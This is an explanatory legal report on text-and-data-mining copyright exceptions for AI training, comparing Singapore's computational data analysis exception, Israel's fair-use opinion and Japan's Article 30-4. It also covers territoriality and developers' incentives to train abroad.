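# Small states' text-and-data-mining exceptions and the reach of AI regulation

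## Text-and-data-mining exceptions and why the place of training matters

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns. Counting how often a word appears in ten thousand novels is TDM, and many laws treat training an AI model on billions of web pages as a form of it. Such analysis starts with copying, and much of what developers copy is under copyright. They therefore need either the owners' permission or a rule that makes permission unnecessary, such as a TDM exception, which is a provision of copyright law that allows copying for TDM.

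National laws on copying works to train models differ widely. Singapore and Israel, both small states, have gone further than most in allowing it, and larger countries cite them in debates over their own laws. Copyright law generally applies only within a country's borders, but a trained model can be sent abroad as a file or offered there as an online service, so a developer can train in one country and sell in another. If enough developers do this, permissive states may weaken the rules of stricter ones. The permissive states may hope to get something from developers in return.

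### Why training involves copying

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, describes how developers set them. The weights start out random. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and gives each a number. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. For example, training on the words "There are few" in *Pride and Prejudice* raises the probability that the next word is "people". Another book with the same words might raise the probability of "sights". Developers repeat this process over very large collections of text. Google researchers trained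 one 2022 model on more than two billion documents, including four million books.

Developers first copy works when they collect data, by scraping websites with automated tools or downloading ready-made archives such as Common Crawl, which holds more than 250 billion web pages. Some have used pirate sources. The Pile, a public dataset, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing tracker. Developers make further copies as they convert and filter the files and merge them into subsets. To train at speed, they must also copy the dataset onto fast storage.

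During training, the software loads batches of text into memory, and it is less clear whether this counts as copying. US law counts a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". One appeals court found that software in a computer's working memory met that test, and another found that video data held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not. The answer matters little, because the developer made lasting copies before training began, and deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo that copying.

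The finished model may also contain copies, because a model can memorise training works, storing them closely enough to reproduce them. When an image model receives the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and returns a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data, the weights must contain that portrait in some form. A model could keep some works even though it is too small to keep them all. Sceptics note that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, against some 80,000 gigabytes of training images, but this only rules out keeping everything. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copying the weights infringes only where the model has memorised substantial protected expression from the work in dispute.

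Copyright law applies to training because of this copying. Owners hold an exclusive right to reproduce their works, and in the EU that right covers temporary and permanent copies, by any means and in any form. Meta, among other developers, argues that training serves to identify language patterns and not to extract anyone's expression. If so, that may be a reason to excuse the copies, but the developer has still made them. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) likewise treats the training of a language model as involving acts of reproduction under EU law. Maciej Szpunar advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as an Advocate General, and his opinions do not bind its judges.

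### Input stage and output stage

Lawyers divide the life of a model into an input stage, which runs from data collection to the end of training, and an output stage, which covers what the model produces for its users. A developer with a complete defence for its training copies can still infringe when the model reproduces a film still or a news story, and users have got commercial systems to reproduce both. A model that never reproduces anything recognisable may still have been trained on unlawful copies. TDM exceptions apply to the input stage. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, points out that neither the EU exceptions nor the British one covers passing the copies on or communicating the results of the mining.

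Some products blur the distinction between training and output. Many chatbots fetch web pages when a user asks a question and copy them into the material from which the model composes its answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over both training and retrieval, and its case became the first on generative AI to reach the CJEU. According to the CJEU press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. He also advised that reusing press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. His questions at the hearing had challenged the distinction between training and output, prompting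 an objection from Guadamuz (2026) in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*.

### Types of regime

For a commercial developer at the input stage, national laws fall into roughly five types.

| Type of regime | May a commercial developer train without permission? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open exception | Yes | Singapore |
| Exception with opt-out | Yes, unless the owner has reserved the work | Germany |
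| Research-only exception | No | United Kingdom |
| Case-by-case fair use | Depends on how a court weighs several factors | United States |
| Licence required | No | Australia |

An opt-out is a rights owner's reservation that takes a work out of a TDM exception. For online works, EU law requires the reservation to be machine-readable. Many exceptions also require lawful access, so the developer must have obtained the work legally, for example without breaking through a paywall. Fair use is an open-ended defence in American law, and the defendant bears the burden of proof. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. A developer who relies on fair use learns whether the copying was lawful only after someone has sued. A country can have more than one type of exception. Germany, like every EU member, has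 a research exception alongside the one with an opt-out.

Whether an exception for text and data mining (TDM) covers the training of a generative model is disputed. The copyright lawyer Jonathan Band points out that TDM also includes projects that generate no new text, such as searching thousands of novels for words like "joy" and "mirth" or training a classifier to recognise happy characters. He argues that training a generative model always involves TDM, and that the EU, Japanese and Singaporean exceptions for general use are worded broadly enough to include it. Rosati argues that no exception covers the whole process, because mining is one part of training and training involves other acts that copyright restricts. On that reading, developers will need licences almost everywhere.

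The opinion in the Like Company case supports the broader reading. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German news report, Szpunar considers that the EU exception usually covers training if the developer avoids obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. The judges have not ruled yet, and they may not decide the point if they accept the advice that the training questions are inadmissible.

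Scholars also differ on how far apart the regimes are. Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, see countries converging on the position that some training needs no permission, which they call a "race to the middle". In their account, the debate has moved from whether to allow unlicensed training to the circumstances in which it should be allowed. Mazzi and Di Lazzaro, reviewing 22 jurisdictions in *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy*, find that many remain cautious about training without consent and that only a few, including Japan and Singapore, allow it under specific conditions. The findings are compatible, because countries can agree on the principle and still attach very different conditions to it. Commercial developers bear the cost of those conditions, and Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, accordingly treats the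 choice of where to train as a legal question in its own right.

### Trained under one law, sold under another

Territoriality means that a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. Under a related choice-of-law rule, courts apply the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. In the EU, this rule is in Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation. Poesen explains how the two rules combine in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*. If an owner relies on the copyright law of country X, that law decides whether an infringement took place, but it protects only against acts on the territory of X. If the developer downloaded and stored the works on a server in country Y, the claim under the law of X fails. The owner may still have a claim in Y, if Y protects the work, but that claim is subject to any exceptions Y allows.

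Suppose a German company trains a model on a French novelist's books, and all the copying takes place on rented servers in Singapore. Claims under French and German law both fail because nobody copied anything in either country, even though the company has its headquarters in Germany. Singaporean law applies, and the company can plead Singapore's open exception. But the law of the place where each copy is made governs that copy, so if the company's engineers first downloaded the books in Munich and then sent them to Singapore, German law would govern the download.

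The company then offers the finished model to customers in France. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) gives the orthodox position that training abroad falls under the rules of the country where it takes place, even if the model later reaches the European market. The sale therefore does not bring the earlier copying under French law. French law still governs what happens in France, so it applies if the chatbot reproduces a page of the novel for a reader in Paris, and arguably also if someone copies the weights to a server in Lyon and the model has memorised the book. The company has avoided the input-stage rules of its main market but remains subject to the output-stage ones. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means locating an activity where the rules are lighter while still selling where they are stricter.

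Lawyers have looked for a different connecting factor that would close the gap. One candidate, which the scholar Peukert called *lex scraping*, is the law of the country whose servers held the works before the developer copied them. Another is the law of the developer's home country. Poesen finds that both recreate the problem, since owners could move their works to servers in protective countries and developers could move their residence to lenient ones. Poesen considers it more promising to ask where an infringement has its effects. If a developer trains abroad on works with European copyright and markets the model in Europe, the owners probably feel the harm in Europe. Legislators can also leave copyright's territorial scope unchanged and use a market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells in a market, wherever production took place. Scholars disagree about whether Article 53 of the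 EU's AI Act is such a rule for copyright.

### When moving pays

How much a developer gains by moving depends on how much of the strict law stays behind. The following condition is an illustration with invented numbers. Let L be the cost that the strict law imposes on a developer who trains at home, counting both licences and legal risk. Let M be the extra cost of training elsewhere, such as dearer computing, relocated staff or delay. Let r be the share of L that follows the model back into the strict market, through liability for outputs or through a market-access rule. Staying costs L and moving costs M + rL, so moving pays when

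(1 − r) × L > M.

In this example, a developer faces a cost of L = 100 where it now trains, and moving training elsewhere costs M = 20. If none of the first cost still applies after the move (r = 0), the developer gains 80 by moving. If half of it still applies, the gain is 30. At r = 0.8 the developer breaks even, and at higher shares moving loses money. In general, the break-even share is 1 − M/L.

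A strict country that raises L without raising r makes leaving more attractive. With L = 200 and the same M, moving pays until r reaches 0.9. The result also depends on M, which differs greatly between developers. If moving costs 60, the break-even share falls to 0.4 at the original L. If the developer already rents its computing abroad, M is close to zero and moving pays at almost any r below 1. A developer may also have trained abroad anyway, for cheap electricity or available chips, in which case copyright does not explain the location. The condition also leaves out the option of not selling in the strict market.

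A small state attracts training only if its total cost is lower than that of the developer's next-best location, which is often the United States. The share of the legal cost that follows the model into the strict market is the same wherever training took place, so the comparison depends only on M plus the legal cost of the place itself. Suppose that training in the small state costs 20 extra and carries no copyright risk, while training in the United States costs 5 extra and carries an expected litigation bill of 10. The developer chooses the United States, at 15 against 20. If American courts turned against fair use and the expected bill rose to 25, the American total would be 30 and the developer would choose the small state, even though that state's law had not changed. Qualcomm told the U.S. Copyright Office that a stricter or uncertain US law would create "unavoidable incentives" to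 move AI development to other countries, though a technology company has an obvious interest in that prediction.

A small state here means one of roughly ten million people or fewer, whose home market alone rarely justifies changing a model. Singapore and Israel qualify. Japan, Britain, Australia and the EU are larger, but each allows a comparison that the small states do not. Japan has both an open exception and a large home market, which helps to separate the effect of the law from the effect of size. Britain and Australia have stricter laws, and their debates over reform have included the argument that developers will go elsewhere. The EU has so many customers that few large developers want to give them up, so its rules do more than any other jurisdiction's to determine r.

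## Singapore's computational data analysis exception

Singapore has a fair use provision, based on the American model, that could have covered AI training. According to *Text and data mining in Singapore*, an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, fair use seemed too unpredictable to support a growing AI sector, and a specific exception followed a public consultation that began in 2016. A government review report of January 2019 explained why the exception should extend to commercial work. Parliament debated the bill in September 2021, and the Copyright Act 2021 took effect on 21 November, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

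Edwin Tong, then Second Minister for Law, told Parliament that people could rely on the new provision to train an AI program without seeking permission from each rights owner. He said it would support the country's Smart Nation digital technology initiatives, data-driven innovation and the growth of the AI and technology sectors. These industrial policy aims explain why the exception neither lets rights owners opt out nor requires users to pay them.

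### What counts as computational data analysis

Singapore's statutory term for TDM is computational data analysis (CDA). Section 243 of the *Copyright Act 2021* (Law Revision Commission, 2021) lists two forms: using a computer program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work "as an example of a type of information or data" to improve a program's functioning in relation to that type. The section's only illustration is using images to train a program to recognise images. Because the definition opens with "includes", other kinds of analysis may also qualify.

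The illustration describes a classifier, and some rights owners and lawyers doubt that section 244 covers models that write or draw. They argue that Parliament passed it before the generative AI boom, and that a developer who trains a generative model copies works partly to generate output, which is a purpose other than analysis. The Ministry of Law and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore rejected both arguments in *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026). In their view, Parliament chose technology-neutral wording on purpose, Singapore's courts read statutes in the light of later inventions, and the limit on purpose applies only to the training phase. Commercial training qualifies because section 244 has no condition about commercial use.

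The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a body for the legal profession, reaches the same conclusion from the wording of the definition. A developer who trains a model on texts uses them as examples to improve a computer program, as the second half of the definition describes.

The Academy is less comfortable with Tong's reassurance to Parliament that CDA does not harm owners' reputational and commercial interests because it treats works as data points and makes no use of their expressive nature. Word choice, word order and grammar are how an author expresses ideas, and a program can hardly analyse a novel without them. The section does not limit analysis to the unprotected parts of a work, and Singapore's courts do not let a minister's speech override clear statutory text. This strengthens the developer's position, but it also weakens Tong's reassurance, which relied on owners' expression going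 unused.

### The five conditions

If five conditions are met, section 244 allows a person to copy works of every kind, including books, music, films, images and broadcasts, as well as recordings of performances. The person may make many copies and store them.

The person must make the copy for computational data analysis (CDA) or to prepare the work for it. Preparation includes removing duplicates, resizing images and splitting text into tokens. Some lawyers have asked whether tokenising a book makes an "adaptation" of it, since making adaptations is a separate exclusive right that the section does not mention. The Academy thinks it does not, partly because a list of tokens may not be a translation into another language, and partly because an automated process produces the list without human authorship.

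A person who makes a copy for computational data analysis must not use it for anything else. A company that copies a newspaper's archive for training cannot also let its staff read the archive as a news service. The exception also does not cover what the finished model produces. A chatbot that looks up the stored articles and repeats them to users would probably breach the ban on other uses. The Intellectual Property Office lists bots that replicate works in this way, without safeguards, among the higher infringement risks.

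**Limits on supply.** A person relying on the exception may share the copy with others only so that they can verify the results, or for collaborative research or study related to the analysis. Publishing a training dataset for anyone to download therefore seems to fall outside the exception, even if the publisher collected it lawfully.

This condition also causes problems for ordinary businesses. A hospital group may hire a specialist firm to build a model from medical texts. If the group hands over its copies, it has supplied them to someone who is neither checking its results nor clearly collaborating in its research. If it instead gives the firm access to copies on servers the group controls, it may not have supplied anything. The Academy thinks joint work on a model might count as collaboration, but finds no clear support in the text for full outsourcing. One of its two reform proposals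 would expressly allow a person to supply copies to someone who carries out the analysis on that person's behalf.

The person must have lawful access to the material. Under the section's two illustrations, a person lacks lawful access if they get round a paywall or breach a database's terms of use. Access is judged at the time of copying, so a developer who copied an open page may keep using the copy after the publisher puts the page behind a paywall.

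**Pirated sources.** A developer that uses an infringing copy keeps the exception only if it does not know that the copy is infringing. An article that a blogger reposted without permission will often meet this condition, because a developer collecting millions of pages is unlikely to know about the infringement. If the copy comes from what the Act calls a "flagrantly infringing online location", such as a pirate library, the developer must also show that it could not reasonably have known. The Act also allows infringing copies when they are necessary for a purpose prescribed in regulations. Outside that case, a developer that knowingly trained on pirated books, like those in the public dataset The Pile, could not rely on section 244.

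Breaking a condition of the exception does not in itself infringe copyright. The developer loses this defence but can still plead fair use, since the Act treats each permitted use as independent. Singapore's fair use provision lists the same four factors as the American one. Relying on it would bring back the uncertainty that the exception was meant to remove.

### Contract terms that cannot remove the exception

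Section 187 prevents rights owners from using contracts to block CDA that copyright law permits. This contract override makes a contract term void to the extent that it excludes or restricts CDA, "directly or indirectly", and applies to contracts made before the Act as well as later ones.

Owners can contract out of most other exceptions, including fair use, if the parties negotiate the contract individually and the term is fair and reasonable. Tong explained the difference by saying that contracts could drastically reduce or even eliminate the benefit of some permitted uses. Tong also told Parliament that analysis works better on complete data, and that excluding some databases could bias the results.

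A term that forbids copying for data analysis is a direct exclusion. A term that allows only non-commercial analysis is a direct restriction, because the statute sets no such limit. The Academy suggests that a term requiring written permission before any copying may be an indirect restriction, since it makes a lawful act depend on the owner's consent.

An owner might also try to escape section 187 by choosing another country's law for the contract. Section 188 voids a choice-of-law clause that would restrict a permitted use if the owner imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the exception, or if the other party was a consumer who lived in Singapore and took the essential steps to make the contract there. A New York publisher that puts New York law in all its business contracts for ordinary commercial reasons appears to meet neither condition, so its ban on AI training might survive in a contract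 with a Singaporean company.

### A news site with three barriers

Suppose a newspaper, the *Harbour Gazette*, publishes its daily news on open pages and keeps its investigations and archive for subscribers. Its terms of use forbid copying for AI training. It also uses robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, to ask all AI crawlers to stay away. A developer whose crawler and storage are both in Singapore wants every article.

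| Barrier | Does it bind the developer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | Yes | Getting round it makes access unlawful |
| Term that forbids AI training | No | Section 187 makes the term void |
| Term on how users may reach the pages, such as a ban on automated tools | Unsettled | It may regulate access, or it may restrict copying indirectly |
| robots.txt file | No | Compliance is voluntary |

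The developer may copy the open pages. The ban on AI training is void. The robots.txt file is neither a contract nor a measure that controls access, because a crawler that ignores it still receives the page. In Germany, by contrast, a machine-readable reservation would prevent commercial developers from relying on the exception for these pages.

If the developer gets round the paywall to copy the subscriber pages, it loses the exception and becomes liable for copyright infringement. It may also face a claim for circumventing an access control measure, and the Computer Misuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computer material.

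The developer could instead buy a subscription. Its access would then be lawful and the *Gazette* could not enforce the ban on AI training, so the developer might train on the whole archive for that price. The *Gazette* would rather sell developers more expensive access, and the government's position is that owners may charge for access for AI training. For this to work, the newspaper has to keep developers from signing up as ordinary readers. It could limit subscribers to personal, non-commercial use, but MinLaw and IPOS list that kind of term among those whose validity is in doubt when they do not mention data analysis. If the term is void, the *Gazette* must rely on technical limits, such as capping the number of articles each subscriber can open.

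### When breach of contract makes access unlawful

Under section 187, an owner's contract terms cannot take the exception away. Yet the second illustration to the lawful access condition in section 244 describes a person who loses the exception by breaching a database's terms of use. The drafters tried to reconcile the two provisions by adding that any terms void under section 187 are ignored. A court must therefore decide whether the term is valid and, if it is, whether breaching it makes access unlawful. Both points are uncertain.

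In assessing whether terms are valid, the Academy distinguishes terms about access from terms about use. For instance, an owner may forbid users to enter the non-public areas of a service, but may not forbid them to analyse what they have lawfully obtained. This distinction is hard to maintain online, because a restriction on reaching a page usually restricts copying it as well. The *Gazette* could replace "no AI training" with "no access by automated means" to much the same effect. According to Mondaq's *Copyright infringement defence for AI machine learning*, section 187 arguably makes restrictions in website terms ineffective, as long as the developer did not bypass a paywall.

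As for unlawfulness, the government's lawyers have read the illustration literally. In Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*, Trina Ha, then chief legal counsel of the Intellectual Property Office, said that a user cannot access material in a database by breaching its terms. The Academy doubts that the statute achieves this. A breach of contract is a private wrong, and a Singapore court has recognised that, where no crime is involved, people may choose to break a private obligation and pay damages. Singapore's courts also hold that an illustration cannot widen or narrow the provision it illustrates. On this argument, a developer who breached a valid database term would owe damages under the contract but would keep its defence to copyright infringement.

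The Academy's other proposal would settle this by stating that a person who obtains access in breach of a contract does not have lawful access, again ignoring void terms. Valid access terms would become much more powerful, because breaching one would expose the developer to a copyright claim, so it would matter more which terms are valid. Owners of online works could recreate an opt-out through careful drafting if courts accepted bans on automated access as valid, but they would have little beyond paywalls and logins if courts treated such bans as void, indirect restrictions on CDA. The Academy warns that its proposal should be read in light of how hard that line is to draw.

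The Academy also raises the wider question of whether only criminal conduct makes access "unlawful". If so, even getting round a digital lock might not count if it gives rise only to a civil claim. MinLaw and IPOS reply that this reading would substantially limit the safeguard.

Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, described the exception's operation and limits as untested in the Singapore courts. The government acknowledged in August 2026 that copyright litigation is limited and that disputes often settle, which leaves judges few opportunities to publish decisions on AI. For now, developers have to rely on official guidance and on arguments like the Academy's. This weakens the exception's main advantage over fair use, which is certainty, though the unresolved questions concern contracts and outsourcing more than the basic permission to train.

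### Copies made outside Singapore

The exception covers only copies made in Singapore. The Act does not say this explicitly, but the Academy infers it from the rule on infringement. A person infringes Singaporean copyright by doing a restricted act in Singapore or authorising someone to do it there. Since a permitted use excuses what would otherwise be an infringement, it must have the same territorial reach. A developer that trains in Virginia therefore cannot rely on section 244, even if its headquarters are in Singapore.

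The exception covers works from almost anywhere. Singapore protects foreign works from countries that belong to the World Trade Organisation or the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which has more than 180 parties. Its regulations apply the rest of the Act to those works too, including the exceptions. A French novelist therefore receives Singaporean copyright and is subject to section 244 in the same way as a local author. Without this rule, foreign authors would have stronger rights in Singapore than local authors do.

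Together, these two rules make the exception matter to other countries. A developer can bring the world's published works within Singapore's law by copying them there, but the permission does not cover the model in other countries. If a copyright owner sues in another country, the developer can still argue territoriality but probably cannot plead section 244, because the court there would apply its own law. The Academy accepts that there is evidence for calling Singapore a safe harbour for developing AI, but does not regard it as one for deploying AI, because a model that produces infringing output can lead to claims in Singapore and abroad.

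### The refusal to let developers break digital locks

Singapore's law protects paywalls and other technical controls against circumvention. In April 2024 the government asked for views on when users should be free to circumvent them. IIPA (2024), an alliance of American copyright industry groups, noted in its submission that the consultation's second annex included a possible exception for CDA, and cautioned against it. Such an exception would have let a developer circumvent these controls to train a model.

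SIIA (2024), an American trade association for software and information companies, argued that letting people bypass digital locks for computational data analysis (CDA) would harm licence sales, both in established markets and in the new market for AI training. Its members use these locks to stop unauthorised access, and it considered CDA too ill-defined to justify an exemption. SIIA also cited the free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore, which protects such locks and allows only narrow exceptions. A small state's trade agreements with larger ones may therefore limit the exceptions it can offer developers.

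The government received 19 responses and decided against the exception in December 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that technology companies had asked for it. The government reasoned that letting developers bypass digital locks would undermine the lawful access condition, which protects copyright owners and encourages licensing of training data. New regulations took effect on 1 January 2025 without any exception for AI.

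Copyright owners cannot opt out of the exception, and contract terms against it are largely void, so their ability to charge depends on controlling access. If the government had also allowed developers to break digital locks, owners would have had almost no way to make them pay.

### Owners' objections and the government's reply

Critics regard the exception as too generous even with digital locks protected. In *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, a post on a copyright blog, Stephens describes it as unlicensed commercial scraping "by another name, with very few limitations". He objects especially to the contract override, which he thinks undermines the sanctity of contracts. *Coming Up in Singapore*, written by the business law firm Bird & Bird as the law was about to change, judged the approach "much more permissive" than the EU's and expected it to lower the cost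 of AI development considerably.

The Leader of the Opposition's *Safeguarding IP Rights of Creatives* (2025) reports that an opposition speech in March 2025 suggested the government consider regulating AI models. The speech cited the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and argued that such duties help copyright owners opt out of TDM. In Singapore, a transparency duty alone would help owners less because they cannot opt out, but it would still help them find out whether a developer had used pirated copies or bypassed a paywall.

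MinLaw and IPOS present licensing as a complement to the exception, and point to paywalls and passwords as ways for owners to earn money from AI training. The conditions of section 244 still leave developers some reasons to buy licences. A licence can provide access to closed archives, permission to share copies with partners, and the right to reproduce articles in a chatbot's answers. It can also cover copying in countries where the exception does not apply, which matters to any developer that does some of its training outside Singapore.

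This reply works best for owners who can restrict access to their work. A publisher of legal databases already sells access and can charge extra for AI training. An illustrator who finds clients by showing pictures on an open website has no access to sell, because developers may copy the pictures without paying. Putting them behind a login would protect them from training but also hide them from customers. The government's argument therefore meets the objection that the exception destroys licensing, but not the complaint of people who need their work to be publicly visible to make a living.

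The Academy sets out the case for giving robots.txt files legal force, which would help the illustrator. Owners could show their work to the public and still refuse copying, and software can read such a file more easily than a contract. But the Academy also notes that website operators might block AI crawlers by default, which could leave the exception with little effect. It would also be odd to enforce a refusal in a text file when the same refusal in a contract is void. This second objection is strong as long as section 187 stands, but it shows only that an opt-out is incompatible with the choice Parliament made in 2021, which the Academy expressly declined to reopen.

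The government has not reopened it either. In the latest consultation, which ran from 26 August to 22 October 2026, MinLaw and IPOS asked whether the exception's scope is clear, which measures owners use to control access, and whether courts, Parliament or non-binding guidance should settle the disputed points. They also asked how to encourage voluntary respect for robots.txt and similar tools, and said technical safeguards should remain non-binding because technology changes faster than legislation. None of the questions on training was about whether Singapore should introduce an opt-out.

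The two agencies also placed Singapore "within the global mainstream", but a note to the same paper groups it with Japan as "broadly permissive" and describes the US and the EU as intermediate. The note more accurately describes what a commercial developer may do with an open web page. Singapore is much closer to other countries on infringing output, and the Academy found in a second report in 2026 that its infringement law was fundamentally sound and adaptable to generative AI.

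## Israel's legal opinion and Japan's non-enjoyment rule

Unlike Singapore, Israel has not enacted a new exception for AI training. Developers there rely on the fair use provision in the Copyright Act 2007 and on an opinion by government lawyers explaining why that provision covers most machine learning. Japan was the first country to adopt a TDM exception, and an expert committee published guidance on the exception's limits in 2024.

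### Israel's reading of its existing law

Israel's Ministry of Justice published *Uses of Copyrighted Materials for Machine Learning* on 18 December 2022, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for lawyers. ChatGPT had been public for less than three weeks. Band reports that the ministry's lawyers hoped to encourage innovation and make Israeli companies more competitive by removing uncertainty about copyright.

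To qualify as fair use in Israel, a use must serve a purpose such as private study, research, criticism or journalistic reporting. It must also be fair, which courts judge on the same four factors as in American law. The ministry's lawyers classed machine learning as private study and research. According to *Innovation and Regulation* (2023), by the law firm Gornitzky & Co., they reasoned that machines, like people, learn by induction from examples, and that the difference in technique should not matter.

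On fairness, the lawyers argued that training is transformative, meaning it puts works to a new purpose. Peled (2023), in *Can Copyrighted Content be Used for Machine Learning?*, gives the example of a self-driving system that learns from films that a pedestrian who disappears behind a car will reappear a few seconds later. This use does not reduce the films' value. The lawyers relied heavily on American legal authority, including *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search database.

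They also argued on economic grounds that a developer would have to negotiate with a vast number of owners, any one of whom could delay or stop the project, while each work contributes very little to a large and varied dataset. This argument is persuasive for scraped web pages, but less so for a newspaper archive or a record catalogue, where one owner can license many works in a single deal.

Herzog's *Ministry of Justice Opinion on the Use of Copyrighted Works* (2023) describes the opinion's two fallback defences. Section 22 of the Act permits incidental use, and the ministry's lawyers thought the individual works in a dataset might be incidental to teaching a computer its task. Section 26 permits transient copies that form part of a technical process, serve only to enable a lawful use and have no significant economic value of their own. This second defence depends on deleting the copies,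 so a developer that keeps its dataset to train the next model cannot use it.

### Single-author datasets, outputs and contracts

The ministry's lawyers excluded datasets that consist only of one author's works if the developer uses them to compete with that author in existing markets. A company that trained a model only on one illustrator's picture books in order to sell similar pictures would need permission. The rule is less clear for a dataset of five illustrators' books. The wording Band quotes refers to "a single author", but law.co.il's *Israeli Ministry of Justice Opines on Fair Use of Copyrighted Content* (2022) describes the exclusion as covering a few creators' works.

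The opinion also leaves outputs to the ordinary rules on infringement. The law firm S. Horowitz's *Copyrighted Works and Training AI Models* points out that the ministry also did not address the fact that companies usually train models to sell products. Peled's example is an easy case because a driving system does not compete with the films it learned from. A model that writes articles may compete with the journalists whose work it learned from, which would make the fourth fairness factor, the effect on the work's value, much harder for the developer to satisfy.

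Many websites forbid copying in their terms of use. Singapore's statute voids terms that forbid data analysis. In Israel, according to Peled, the ministry's lawyers thought such a ban would fail if it counted as an unduly disadvantageous provision in a standard contract. They left open whether an individually negotiated ban would stand.

### What the opinion can and cannot do

The opinion records how government lawyers read a statute. It does not bind the courts, although Herzog and Band both report that lawyers expect judges to give it weight. The ministry could withdraw or replace it without a vote in the Knesset. Withdrawal would not change section 19, the fair use provision, but developers would lose their best evidence of what the section means for training.

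A court ruling against the ministry's reading would be a greater danger to developers than new legislation, which usually governs future conduct. The court would be interpreting an Act that was already in force when they trained their models, so those who had relied on the opinion might turn out to have infringed copyright.

No Israeli judge has decided the point, and Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports no copyright decisions or pending cases on AI in the country. The 2026 edition of Legal 500's guide describes "considerable uncertainty" about scraping data for AI and reports that comprehensive AI legislation is not expected within the next twelve months. The closest precedent is *Ma'ariv v. All You Need*, a district court ruling that refused to enforce terms of use forbidding the copying of advertisements. The judge found no copyright in the advertisements, so the ruling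 offers little guidance on novels or news stories.

The American law on which the ministry's lawyers relied has since become more complicated. In a 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected two of their main arguments, that training is inherently transformative and that it resembles human learning. The following month, two federal rulings in California were more favourable to developers. Barnea Lande's *The Implications of US Court Rulings on Fair Use of AI Training*, a law firm's note to Israeli companies, explains that one judge found it fair for Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but did not excuse its pirated copies. In the other case, Meta won because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of harm to their market. The firm still recommends that companies "refrain from relying on the fair use defense" for training. Law firms tend to be cautious, but the ministry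 published its opinion so that companies could rely on that defence.

Some Israeli lawyers doubt that interpretation can solve the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyrights*, Lichtenstein and Cohen Sidon argue that applying the existing legislation directly does not produce a proper answer for generative models, and propose alternatives.

### Japan's Article 30-4

Japan enacted its first TDM exception in 2009 and replaced it with a broader provision, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in 2018. It took effect on 1 January 2019 (National Law Review, *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright*, 2024). Article 30-4 permits people to use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, as long as their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, defined as extracting, comparing,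 classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements of a large number of works.

Copying a program to find out how it works does not involve enjoying the expression in it, as reading a novel or watching a film does. Training a model ordinarily doesn't either. The drafters regarded such uses as "acts that do not normally harm the interests of the rights holder", since readers and viewers are the people who pay for works. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use.

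In *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, Ueno (2024) considers Japan's exception stronger than those of other countries. Companies can use it as freely as universities, copyright owners cannot opt out, and the law does not require lawful access. Ueno, a professor at Waseda University, has called Japan a "machine-learning paradise", while stressing that the phrase applies only to training, not to infringing output.

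### How the 2024 guidance narrowed the common reading

*Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training* (Stephens, 2024) calls it misinformation to say that Japan had abandoned copyright for AI training, as some commentators concluded from Article 30-4 when generative AI spread in 2023. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers the Act, put the question to a subcommittee of legal experts, including Ueno. They met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024, received 24,938 public comments and published their *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* in March 2024. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the aim was to address concerns without waiting for court precedents to accumulate. Chambers notes that the document is not legally binding.

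The experts concluded that Article 30-4 does not apply if a purpose of enjoyment exists alongside the analysis. Their main example is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of works. If the developer does this to make the model reproduce all or part of the original expression in those works, it needs another legal basis. Chambers gives a second example, a database that stores the content of works as vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a system can output the works' creative expression.

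The developer's purpose is hard to prove from outside. Under the guidance, an output that overlaps with a training work does not normally show that the developer intended enjoyment, but "remarkably" frequent overlaps may count as evidence. The subcommittee added "remarkably" after Ueno objected that an earlier draft without the word might force developers to take precautions against frequent overlaps just to keep the exception.

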